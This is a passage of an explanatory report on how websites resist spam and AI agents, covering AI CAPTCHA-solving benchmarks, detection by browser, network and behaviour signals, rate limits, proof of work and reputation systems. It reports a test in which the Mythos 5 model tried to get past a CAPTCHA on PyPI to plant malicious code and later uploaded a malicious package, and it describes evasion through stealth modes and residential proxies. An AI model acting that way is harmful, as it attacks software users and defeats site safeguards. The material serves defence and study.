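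Two benchmarks published in 2026 also used models that are now old. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate solver for each kind of puzzle to compare the puzzles' weaknesses. *MirrorCAPTCHA* used 1,000 puzzles and gave more weight to the types that visitors meet most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 40.2%, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained on artificial puzzles passed 49.6%.

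Scores like these depend on both the model and the software around it. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Gemini scored zero on all six types that needed dragging or clicking at a particular point in a picture, because the software controlling its browser could do neither. Song, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning under Vision* that most commercial models averaged about 15.7% without step-by-step reasoning, while the researchers' own agent, built around such models, averaged 83.9%.

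All the models above have since been superseded. The most recent comparison of general-purpose models seems to be *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026). It covers ten types of puzzle, from distorted text to restoring a scrambled picture, and includes harder versions of five. For eight types it also checks the solving process, so a correct answer counts only if the clicks and drags leading to it were plausible.

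| Model | Ten types, standard | Five types, harder | Eight types, process checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

All three models read distorted text perfectly, so it no longer offers any protection against them. The last column is more encouraging for site owners. Without the process check, Opus solved 88.0% of the same eight types, so most of its failures there came from how it moved rather than what it answered. Checking how visitors carry out a task may therefore separate agents from people better than making the task harder. But the researchers designed these checks themselves and the models had no practice with them, so the scores may not last.

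Training can raise scores quickly. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training raised a freely available model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports 71.0% on real-world puzzles for another trained solver. Newer tests don't always use newer models. *CaptchaAgent*, from October 2026, reached 46.8% on the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

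There seem to be no published CAPTCHA success rates for the strongest models of late 2026. During a hacking test, though, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model got stuck on a CAPTCHA while trying to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, in order to plant malicious code there. The CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an article that describes the model going over the same images, looking for the shape that didn't match, until the challenge expired.

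One transcript isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and Mythos 5 did eventually upload its malicious package. But the episode shows that a model can be good at writing attacks without being good at picking out shapes. It also shows that persisting can cost much more than using a paid solver, which would have supplied an answer for a fraction of a cent.

### The price of a pass

An agent that fails can usually try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average to pass. A success rate of 60% therefore means about 1.7 attempts per pass, 40% means 2.5, and 24% means a little over 4. An agent that scores 40% on a benchmark fails most single attempts, but with three tries it gets through 78% of the time.

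The number of tries an agent needs matters because many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven wrong answers, as Motoyama and colleagues noted. An agent with a 60% success rate fails five times in a row once in a hundred runs, while one with a 24% success rate does so about once in four. Once the address is blocked, the spammer has to pay for a new one.

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a pass costs *c*/*p* on average. Suppose a solving service charges $3 per thousand answers, or 0.3 cents each. An agent with a 60% success rate is cheaper only if each attempt costs less than 0.18 cents. UNU judges that large-scale solving through a commercial model still costs more than human labour, but that freely available models running on a spammer's own computer have reduced the cost to that of electricity.

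A rough calculation supports this. A graphics card that draws 200 watts for 30 seconds per attempt uses about 0.025 cents' worth of electricity each time, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a 60% success rate, a thousand passes would cost about 42 cents. That excludes the cost of the computer and the internet addresses, but it is already near the bottom of the range that solving services charge.

A CAPTCHA adds roughly 0.1 to 0.5 cents to the cost of an action, whether a worker or a machine solves it. How much that matters depends on the kind of spam. In the invented example from the start, a template post cost 0.01 cents, so a 0.3-cent CAPTCHA makes it 31 times as expensive. Even if one such post in fifty earned its five cents, the average return would be only 0.1 cents, so the CAPTCHA would make a profitable campaign lose money. The agent's post cost one cent and returned 2.5 cents, so it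 still makes a profit when the CAPTCHA raises its cost to 1.3 cents.

The charge per post falls further if the site asks for a CAPTCHA only at registration. For an account that makes twenty posts, it is 0.015 cents per post. Requiring a CAPTCHA before every post would restore the full price, but regular members would have to solve them too.

### The case for keeping puzzles

Companies that sell CAPTCHAs accept much of this economic argument. hCaptcha (2026) argues that its puzzles are still useful because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down, and says that most visitors to its paying customers' sites never see one. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the template example above is a good reason to believe it for cheap bots. A small blog that attracts only template spam may need nothing stronger.

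Another argument is that sites can change their puzzles quickly. Spam defenders usually have to recognise whatever attackers invent, but Motoyama and colleagues pointed out that CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. In December 2009, someone published a program that could read reCAPTCHA's distorted words. Google's service had new pictures by late January, and nobody updated the program.

Halligan's results on unfamiliar puzzles weaken this argument, and a September 2026 study weakens it further. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, describes a solver that learns from the puzzles it meets. It solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 classes and usually picked up a new class after one or two encounters. The researchers then simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator changed the pictures every month to defeat the solver, and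 the solver recovered every time. A simulation leaves out much of what a real company could do, such as blocking the solver's accounts and addresses. But changing the puzzle now seems to protect a site for less time than it did in 2010.

Time limits are another defence, and challenges have expired before GPT-5 and Mythos 5 could finish them. But they only work against slow solvers. In 2025, Halligan typically took about eleven seconds to work out an answer and carry it out, which is well within the human range. A limit short enough to stop it would also shut out many human visitors.

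### What puzzles cost everyone else

If an honest visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, twenty seconds on a CAPTCHA image grid takes about eight cents' worth of it. A spammer pays 0.3 cents to pass the same test, so the test is nearly thirty times as expensive for the visitor the site wants to keep.

Some visitors leave rather than solve a CAPTCHA. In a follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants dropped out before finishing a set of ten puzzles. Participants who met the puzzles while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. A blog commenter faces only one puzzle, but isn't paid to finish it. UNU cites a 2011 case in which a site replaced its CAPTCHA with hidden checks and the share of visitors completing its sign-up form rose from 48% to 64%.

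CAPTCHAs are also harder for some people than for others. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. People with tremors may be unable to drag a slider accurately, and ambiguous instructions are harder for some people with dyslexia or autism.

Blind visitors can't use image grids. Many sites offer a recording of distorted speech instead, but UNU cites research from 2010 in which these audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for visual ones, and up to half of users gave up. Tokens that let other sites accept a check someone has already passed could at least spare people from repeating the test.

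AI agents could help many of these people by filling in forms for them, but a CAPTCHA does not distinguish such an agent from a spammer's bot. It may even hinder the agent more. A spammer can buy the answer, but an operator that respects a site's decision to exclude programs will have the agent stop and hand the puzzle to its user, who may have asked for help because of puzzles like this one.

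## Detecting automation from browsers, networks and behaviour

A CAPTCHA interrupts visitors with a question. A site can also look for signs of automation in the data their computers send anyway, so honest visitors don't have to do anything unless the site misreads the signs.

### Traps in the form

The oldest of these checks are traps that blog and forum owners built into their forms. The best known is the hidden field, or honeypot, an extra text box in the page's code, perhaps named "website", that a styling rule keeps off the screen. People don't see the box, so they leave it empty. A crude script works from the code and fills in every box it finds, so the site can discard any comment that has this one filled in.

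Another trap requires JavaScript, the language of the small programs that run inside web pages. When a browser opens the page, a script adds a value to the form, and the site rejects comments that lack this value. Simple bots download the page's code but can't run its scripts. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested three tools with this limitation in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, and all three failed each of the four checks that ran in the visitor's browser.

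A site can also set a minimum time before it accepts a comment. The server records when it sent the form and rejects a comment that comes back two seconds later, because nobody reads an article and writes a reply that fast.

Each trap exploits a shortcut that makes bulk posting easy. Spammers can get round all three with a real browser or special instructions for each site, but many don't bother. According to DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), simple bots that did nothing to hide made up 49% of the malicious bot traffic it sampled. The traps cost almost nothing, so they are probably still worth having.

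AI agents pass most of these checks by default. An agent that drives an ordinary browser runs the page's scripts, and it is slow. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shop and measured the time between each visitor's first and last request. The median was 4.4 seconds for scripts, 39.4 for people and 43.6 for agents. A ten-second minimum would stop the typical script but let the typical agent through. Xu and Li consider such timings unreliable because scripts can easily be made to wait.

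Agents' responses to hidden fields are harder to predict. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whose Agent Are You?* that some agents work from screenshots, where hidden fields don't appear, while others read the page's code, which can expose content that people never see. An agent that reads the code might fill in the field or recognise it as a trap. There seems to be no published test of how often each happens.

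### The address and the connection

Every request comes from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A site can look up whether the address has sent spam before and whether it belongs to a data centre. Most people browse from homes, offices and phones, so a visitor from a data centre is more likely to be a program.

A website can learn little from the IP address of an agent running on its user's own computer, because the agent shares the user's connection, which has a good history. Fayolle and colleagues ran six agents and several older tools, some of them from university addresses. Even cURL, a simple download tool that includes its name in every request, got past Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode. The researchers concluded that Bot Fight Mode blocked only traffic from known data centres.

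Agents that run in the cloud can hide their origin with a residential proxy, a service that sends traffic through home internet connections. In the same study, data centres accounted for 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses but only 1% of those used by Skyvern, a commercial agent that relied on such proxies. Skyvern's visits came through 34 networks. If a site blocks one of these addresses, the spammer can switch to another, but the household stays blocked.

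The way a visitor opens an encrypted connection gives another clue. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) describes the first message, the Client Hello, which is sent unencrypted. It lists the protocol versions, encryption methods and optional features that the visitor's software supports. The list varies between programs, so a server can condense it into a short code, called a fingerprint, and compare it with the fingerprints of known software.

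Checking a visitor's connection fingerprint catches a script that claims to be Chrome but doesn't open its connection the way Chrome does. An agent that actually uses Chrome passes the check. Xu and Li found that ordinary Chrome had the same fingerprint as several of their automated set-ups.

### Browser traits

Once the page has loaded, its scripts can read much more from the browser, including the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Cloud agents often stand out because their operator runs many copies on the same kind of virtual computer. For example, Fayolle and colleagues and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) both found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels.

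Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on different sets of signals to identify each visitor as human or as a particular tool. Their full dataset contained 1,383 visits.

| Signals | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| IP address | 59.6% |
| Opening of the connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% |
| All signals | 99.3% |

The lower scores are partly due to the classifier confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a site owner who only wants to know whether a visitor is automated. The high scores are less impressive than they look. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers, so the test can't show how often the classifier would mistake a member of the public for a bot.

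Some agents have a "stealth" mode meant to hide automation, but it has often made them easier to detect. Changing one trait tends to make it contradict another. For example, the version number in a browser's requests may differ from the one it gives to the page's scripts.

Wang and colleagues had less success with browser traits, which alone gave an F1 score of 0.82. This score combines the share of each group that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Three of the agents had identical traits when they ran on the same Mac, because all three reported the Mac's own features. An agent running on a customer's computer could therefore look much like the customer.

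### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Behaviour distinguished agents from people far better. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each through three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. They compared these sessions with 546 sessions from 56 students. Detection based on behaviour alone had an F1 score of 0.999, and adding browser traits raised it to 1.0.

Several agents pasted their text or filled the box directly. Others pressed keys, but averaged less than a hundredth of a second between them. The students typed much more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Their pointers moved continuously across the page, whereas the agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked.

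Cloudflare's free tools blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

Behavioural evidence takes time to collect. The classifier's score levelled off after about three minutes using behaviour alone and one minute with browser traits added. Someone posting a short comment may leave the page before then.

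Cloudflare now sells a system called Precursor that monitors behaviour throughout a visit. According to Elmore and Wolters in *Introducing Precursor*, it records pointer movement, typing rhythm and which part of the page is active, then looks for contradictions, such as keystrokes when no text box is selected. They argue that a bot can pass a single check much more easily than it can imitate a person for an entire session. That is plausible, but they give no error rates.

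### When the agent or the site changes

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which the classifier had already seen the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser traits added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Kang and colleagues identified six agents, human visitors and older crawlers with 100% accuracy, but on their own test site. After only three requests, their F1 score was just above 0.60.

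In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 language models was driving an agent. Its F1 score averaged about 0.75 across four sets of tasks and reached 0.96 for the easiest model. When the researchers changed the software that connected the model to the browser, the classifier did little better than guessing. Training it on both kinds of software brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

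Random delays between actions also made the classifier less accurate, until the researchers retrained it on visits with such delays. A detection company can do the same if it keeps collecting new examples of each agent.

Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether people could be distinguished from agents, which may be an easier problem. All seven agents in Wang's study had pointers that jumped, so that sign might also work for an unfamiliar agent. But developers could change this behaviour, and Wang and colleagues expect detection to get harder as agents become more humanlike. These signals also don't help with requests that go straight to a site's programming interface, because, as Pogorelec notes, such requests may never run the scripts that collect them.

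The human samples are the weakest part of this research. All four of Xu and Li's classifiers recognised every human visit in the test, but there were only 24, from four people. Even if the visits were independent, 24 correct results would be compatible with an actual false-positive rate of almost 12%. In the earlier example in which 1% of visitors were abusive, the false-positive rate had to be below 1% for even half of the blocks to be correct.

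### DataDome's test of 21,491 sites

Most popular sites seem to use little of this technology, at least on their front pages. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites. Of these sites, 65.3% let all ten through, 2.4% stopped all ten, and 5.5% stopped every basic bot. DataDome counted a bot as stopped if the site blocked or challenged it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*.

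The test is good evidence that a simple bot can open most homepages, but weaker evidence for DataDome's claim that the sites are unprotected. One visit to a homepage does no harm, and an owner may sensibly reserve checks for the login page and the comment form. The test also included no human visitors, so a site that blocked everyone would have received a perfect score.

DataDome reports that 8.4% of the sites it tested in 2024 had full protection. The share dropped to 2.8% the next year and to 2.4% the year after. But the 2026 test added harder bots, including some that posed as well-known AI agents, so the last drop may not mean that any site's defences got worse.

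In DataDome's *Key findings 2025 Global Bot Security Report* (2025), sites using well-known protection products detected between 6% and 42% of the test bots. DataDome sells its own bot protection, which it left out of the comparison. Buyers would learn much more from an independent test that included DataDome's product and counted the people wrongly blocked.

### People who look like bots

People can also show the signs used to detect agents. Blind people who use screen readers, which read the page aloud, usually navigate with the keyboard, so they may never move the pointer. People who dictate their comments or paste them from another program don't type letter by letter. Some privacy tools hide or standardise a browser's traits, which can create the same contradictions as an agent's stealth mode.

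Shared connections cause similar trouble. A company may send all its employees' traffic through one proxy, and a VPN (a service that hides its customers' addresses) may put thousands of strangers behind one address. If one of them sends spam, the address's bad record counts against the others too. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that some people don't know their connection passes through a proxy, so advising them to turn it off doesn't help.

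No one seems to have published error rates for any of these groups, and an overall rate can hide a high rate within one group. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate visitors, or 198 people. If those 198 were all the site's screen-reader users, the overall rate would still be 2%, but the site would have shut out all of them. A site can limit the harm by holding a comment for review when a signal is suspicious, instead of refusing anyone because of one signal.

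Better detection also means monitoring visitors more closely. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* calls Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring because it adds a script to every page of a participating site. This means that readers who never post anything are monitored too. Cloudflare says the script records typing rhythm but not which keys visitors press, and that it doesn't tie the results to user accounts.

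### Automated, but for what purpose?

Even a perfect detector of automation can't identify which visits a site should want, as the earlier example of the 300 AI assistants showed. Cloudflare writes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans".

Some visits are part human and part automated. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that control often passes from a person to an agent and back during one visit, for example when a shopper leaves the checkout to an assistant. Blocking the visitor as soon as the pointer starts to jump would lose the sale.

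Xu and Li tested a reversed CAPTCHA, designed to admit AI agents and keep out simple scripts. Visitors had to answer a question about a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words. Eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right, while two scripts got 21% and 4%. But as Xu and Li acknowledge, a spammer can use a language model too, so a correct answer shows only that the visitor used some computing power.

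A visitor's behaviour over time reveals more about its purpose. An assistant checking an order logs in to one account and looks at one order, whereas a password-testing bot tries many accounts. On a forum, a user's agent might read a thread and ask a question, while a spammer's agent replies in forty threads and recommends the same shop in each.

Both agents could run on the same software, and their first posts could look equally innocent. A site that judges by the sequence therefore has to let some spam through before it sees the pattern. If the spammer spreads the forty replies over forty accounts and forty home connections, the site has to compare accounts, much as a pooled filter compares blogs.

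## Rate limits and proof of work

A rate limit caps the number of requests or posts that one source can make in a given time. It applies to people and programs alike, so the site doesn't need to tell them apart, and an agent gains nothing by imitating a person. Deciding what counts as one source is the hard part.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a limit is the token bucket. The site keeps an imaginary bucket for each source, which starts full with B tokens. Each post uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. A source with an empty bucket has to wait for a new token before it can post.

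In any period of length T, a source can spend at most the B tokens it already had and the rT tokens that arrive. The most it can post is therefore

B + rT.

If B is 5 and one token arrives every hour, the limit is 5 + 24 = 29 posts in a day.

The starting tokens let people post in bursts. Someone can answer five replies in ten minutes without being blocked, while a flat rule of one post an hour would block four of the answers. Over longer periods, the refill rate matters far more. In 30 days the same source could make 725 posts, only five of them from the starting tokens.

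A spammer with 1,000 sources has 1,000 buckets, and can make 29,000 posts a day.

### Posing as many people

Getting round a limit in this way is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without a central server. Such a network might store copies of a file on several members' machines in case one of them is hostile, but the copies offer no protection if all those members are really one machine.

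Douceur asked how a computer could check that strangers were distinct if no trusted authority vouched for them. The computer could give each stranger a task that uses up a resource, such as computing time. But an attacker with n times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as n members. If a phone can do the task, a machine a thousand times as fast can pass as a thousand phones.

The computer would also have to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker could finish one task and start the next under another name. A comment form can't test everyone at once, because its visitors arrive at different times.

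The strength of a limit therefore depends on what another identity costs. If an identity costs *c* and allows *n* posts, it adds *c*/*n* to the cost of each post. For example, an internet address that costs a spammer ten cents a day and allows 29 posts a day adds about 0.34 cents per post. This is roughly as much as a CAPTCHA adds, so the agent's campaign in the invented example would still make money. A limit of one post a day would add the full ten cents and make the campaign lose money, but it would also restrict honest members to one post a day.

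### What to count

| Limit per | What a spammer needs to get another | Who else the limit can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Another connection, often from a residential proxy | People who share an address |
| Account | An email address and a new registration | Newcomers, if new accounts get a lower limit |
| Device | Another device, or software that imitates one | People who share a computer or use an unusual one |
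| Payment card | Another card, possibly a stolen one | People who have no card or want to stay anonymous |

Limits by IP address are the easiest to apply because they work before anyone logs in. In an example from Cloudflare, a site allows ten requests a second from an ordinary address and 100 from one that many people share. The higher limit is fairer to people who share an address, but a spammer at that address can use all of it.

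The administrators of kernel.org, which distributes the source code of the Linux operating system, found that crawlers could easily get new IP addresses. According to It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power*, they first banned single addresses, which worked until the bots spread across whole ranges. They then blocked entire networks, which worked until the bots switched to millions of home and mobile addresses.

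New accounts are easy to create too, and XRumer could open its own Gmail accounts years ago. A site can recognise a device by a cookie or a fingerprint, but software can change both. A secret key built into the hardware is harder to fake. However, Cloudflare warns that requiring a manufacturer's proof that a device is genuine would exclude people with older devices.

A payment card is probably the hardest of the four to replace, since a bank has usually checked who holds it, but few people would enter a card number to comment on a recipe.

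Cloudflare describes the underlying problem as a trilemma, in which a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can open a new account and lose nothing. Cloudflare is working on private rate limits, which would let visitors prove they are within a limit without revealing who they are.

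### Charging in computing time

A site can also require proof of work for each request instead of counting identities. The visitor's computer has to solve a problem before the site accepts the request. Making 29,000 posts then takes a spammer the same amount of work whether they use one address or 1,000.

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring computation for each email after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. The sender's computer would solve a problem based on the message, the recipient and the time, and the recipient's mail program would check the answer. Solving the problem had to be moderately hard, taking perhaps ten seconds, while checking it had to be easy, taking perhaps a hundredth of a second. Solving many problems together also had to require as much computation per problem as solving them separately,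 or bulk senders would do less work per message.

One of their suggestions was to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is 7, then 3 is a square root of 2, because 3² is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. For a prime of about 300 digits, finding the root takes roughly a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one.

Dwork and Naor knew that some bulk mail is welcome, such as a conference's call for papers. Two of their other computational problems had a secret shortcut that a trusted agent could use to solve them quickly for approved senders who paid a fee. Recipients could also list friends whose messages needed no proof of work.

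Adam Back, unaware of this work, proposed a simpler scheme in 1997 and later described it in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002). The scheme uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer adds a number to a text that includes the recipient's address, then keeps changing the number until the hash begins with k zero bits.

Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so the search takes 2^k tries on average. With k = 16 that is 65,536 tries, and each further bit doubles the number. The recipient can check the answer by computing the hash once. Back suggested that a server could raise the difficulty when it was busy. He acknowledged that the scheme favours people with fast processors, the same kind of advantage that Douceur's ρ measures.

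### Laurie and Clayton's calculation

Proof of work can stop spam only if some level of difficulty is too high for spammers but bearable for everyone else. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) looked for that level in two ways.

Laurie and Clayton first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A $500 machine that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring the total to about a dollar. They allowed the spammer another dollar a day in profit. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return if sending became harder. At that price, a spammer would earn the required two dollars by sending 2,000 emails a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so limiting a machine to 2,000 emails means making each one take 86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds of work.

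The other calculation assumed that spammers use a million hijacked PCs and pay nothing for them. At the time, people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Reducing spam to 1% of that would leave 250 million spam emails a day, or 250 for each hijacked PC. The proof of work for each email would then have to take 346 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A cap of 2,000 a day is 33 times that average, and a cap of 250 is about four times. But spammers would buy fast machines while honest people used what they had, and even the fairest puzzles of the time ran four times as fast on the best machines as on the worst. That difference reduced the margin for the 2,000 cap from 33 to about eight.

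Some honest people send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that 1.56% had sent more than four times the average. An hourly limit would affect more customers, because most people's computers, unlike a spammer's, don't run all night. A cap of 250 emails a day works out to about 11 an hour, and 13% of customers had exceeded that rate.

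The first version of the paper contained a tenfold error. Back (2004) reported in *Reusable hashcash for spam prevention* that correcting it made the economic calculation ten times more favourable to his scheme but did not affect the calculation about hijacked PCs. He also objected that a scheme could require work only when a sender writes to someone for the first time. Laurie (2004) replied in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* that such schemes might change the result but would add many complications. Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable, according to CircleID.

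Most people post only a few comments a day, so each comment could require a longer computation, but comment spam can also earn more per message. The agent in the invented example makes a profit of 1.5 cents per post. If a computer costs a dollar a day, as Laurie and Clayton assumed, the work would have to take nearly 22 minutes to wipe out that profit. An honest commenter with an equally fast computer would wait just as long. Work costing as much as a 0.3-cent CAPTCHA would still take more than four minutes.

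### Anubis

Proof of work returned to the web in January 2025, this time as a defence against crawlers. The programmer Xe Iaso wrote a program called Anubis after Amazon's crawler overloaded a server that held Iaso's code. According to *Anubis (software)*, most of its users are open-source projects and sites that host code. These sites are easy to overload because they build many pages on request, such as comparisons of two versions of a file.

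Anubis sits between the internet and the site. Iaso, in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, describes how a visit to the original version went:

1. Anubis looked at the name that the visitor's software gave for itself. Nearly all browsers include the word "Mozilla", as do most crawlers that pose as browsers. Anubis let through anything without that word.
2. If the visitor had no valid cookie from an earlier visit, Anubis sent a page with a script and a challenge.
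3. The script searched for a number that, when added to the challenge, gave a hash with enough leading zeros.
4. Anubis checked the answer and returned a signed cookie, which was valid for a week. It rechecked the work at random on later requests.

Tumbleson (2026), in *Anubis*, describes how a hobby site with statistics for the video game Halo Infinite used the proof-of-work tool Anubis. Traffic had risen from 50,000 requests a day to more than four million, although the game drew only about 2,000 players a day. In about the first six hours, Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges. Visitors solved 1,479 of them (0.3%), taking 367 milliseconds on average. Server load fell enough for the site to run normally again.

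The crawlers probably failed because they never ran the script. The amount of work can't explain the result, since one computer could have solved all 468,000 challenges in about two days at 367 milliseconds each, which would cost about two dollars at a dollar a day. Iaso says that the most common crawlers can't run JavaScript, and that a crawler that does solve the challenge is allowed in because it is then "functionally a browser". For most crawlers, then, Anubis works like the JavaScript trap in a comment form.

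Crawlers appear to have adapted to proof of work at kernel.org. The site's administrator, who posts as Ryabitsev-Prime, introduced it reluctantly because "all other options are currently worse", and set the difficulty at four zeros. The administrator later found evidence that bots were solving challenges with five zeros. At one point the administrator counted about 40,000 requests a minute, and Anubis and an analysis of the requests together removed only about 45% of them. A post quoted in Willison (2026), *7th September 2026*, says that kernel.org uses more processor time showing code changes to scrapers than on all legitimate access.

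### A data centre and an old phone

Techaro, Iaso's company, argues on the challenge page, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, that the work is negligible for one person but adds up for a company that scrapes on a huge scale. Ormandy (2025) calculated the total in *Anubis*. Anubis counts zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so four zeros take 2^16 tries on average. A small cloud machine that Google offers for free made about 2^21 tries a second. Perhaps 11,508 sites used Anubis, a number Ormandy took from the project's bookmarks on GitHub. The free machine could do the work for a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

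Raising the difficulty doesn't close the gap, because each extra zero makes the work take 16 times as long for everyone. In the table below, the first visitor time is Tumbleson's measurement, and the other times are calculated from it and Ormandy's speed figure.

| Zeros required | Average tries | Tumbleson's typical visitor | Ormandy's free cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.4 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
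| 5 | 1,048,576 | 6 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 94 seconds | 8 seconds |

On a phone ten times slower than Tumbleson's typical visitor, the three levels would take about four seconds, one minute and 16 minutes. The number of tries also varies by chance, and about one visitor in twenty needs at least three times the average. Ryabitsev-Prime wrote that six zeros would leave the site usable only to "extremely patient people".

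Ormandy's estimate assumes that a crawler keeps its cookies. A crawler that threw its cookie away after every request would have to solve a new challenge each time. To keep up 40,000 requests a minute when challenges require five zeros, it would need about 330 of those small machines, a real but modest expense for an AI company. If the crawler keeps its cookie, the site can limit each cookie's request rate with its own token bucket, as a commenter suggests in *anubis works*. The crawler then has to either slow down or solve another challenge.

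Scraper operators may not be paying for the computing that proof of work requires. People in the kernel.org discussion didn't know whether the bots did the work on a central server or on the home devices whose connections they used. If they used the home devices, the computing would be free to the operators, as it was for spammers with hijacked PCs. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN gave a similar reason for not being tempted by Anubis, a proof-of-work tool. He argued that scrapers don't run on their owners' computers, so the owners hardly care how much processor time they use.

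Honest visitors can lose access altogether. The original version locked out people who had turned off JavaScript or cookies, or who used text-only browsers or old machines. Ormandy ran into Anubis while trying to read kernel.org without a desktop browser. Techaro's *Anubis* calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" that may also block useful bots such as the Internet Archive's.

Iaso writes in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version will offer a puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processor time. Memory speed varies less between machines than processor speed does, so this should narrow the gap between a server and a phone. The puzzle won't keep out an AI agent that controls an ordinary browser, because the browser solves it without the agent's help.

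### Limits against capable agents

Rate limits remain useful for protecting a server, since a request uses the same resources whoever sends it. They work best when they reflect the resources each request uses. A site could count a stored page as one token and a page it has to compute as fifty. According to Borisov's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, Kernel.org is considering something similar. It may limit resource-intensive actions for anonymous visitors and reduce the number of pages that crawlers can find. Other site operators would rather charge crawlers money.

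A site can also set a single limit on posts from all new accounts combined, which spammers can't raise by creating more accounts. If a forum accepts 50 such posts an hour, its moderators never have to read more than that. But spammers can take most of those places and shut out real newcomers. If 1,000 bots and ten people each submit a post and the forum picks 50 at random, each person has about a 5% chance of having their post accepted.

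No practical rate limit stops an agent that needs only one persuasive post. A brand that plants a recommendation on Reddit, or a fake artist who writes to one author on AO3, may need to send only one message. Rate limits still make it harder to do this a thousand times from the same account.

Rate limits by address can also hurt honest agents more than spammers. Suppose that 1,000 members of a forum use the same AI assistant, which reaches the forum through ten addresses. If each address is limited to 29 posts a day, the members can make only 290 posts a day in total, so each day at least 710 members can't post. A spammer with 1,000 home connections can make a hundred times as many posts. The forum could give each of the assistant's users a separate limit, but it would have to trust the assistant's operator to identify them truthfully.

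## Accounts and reputation

A reputation system ties an account's privileges to its owner's past behaviour, so members with a good record can do more than strangers, whereas a rate limit gives every account the same allowance.

### How sites award trust

The simplest reputation check is a WordPress setting that holds a visitor's first comment until the site owner approves it. Later comments under the same name and email address appear at once. A spammer can get through by posting something harmless first and the advertisement afterwards.

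Larger sites let members judge one another. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, an upvote on an answer earns its writer ten points, and members have long needed 50 points to comment on other people's posts. Reddit calls its points karma, and each of its forums can turn away accounts that have too little karma or are too new. Discourse, a widely used forum program, has trust levels that depend partly on how much members read. By default, newcomers reach the first level after opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes reading. Until then they can include only a few links and can't send private messages.

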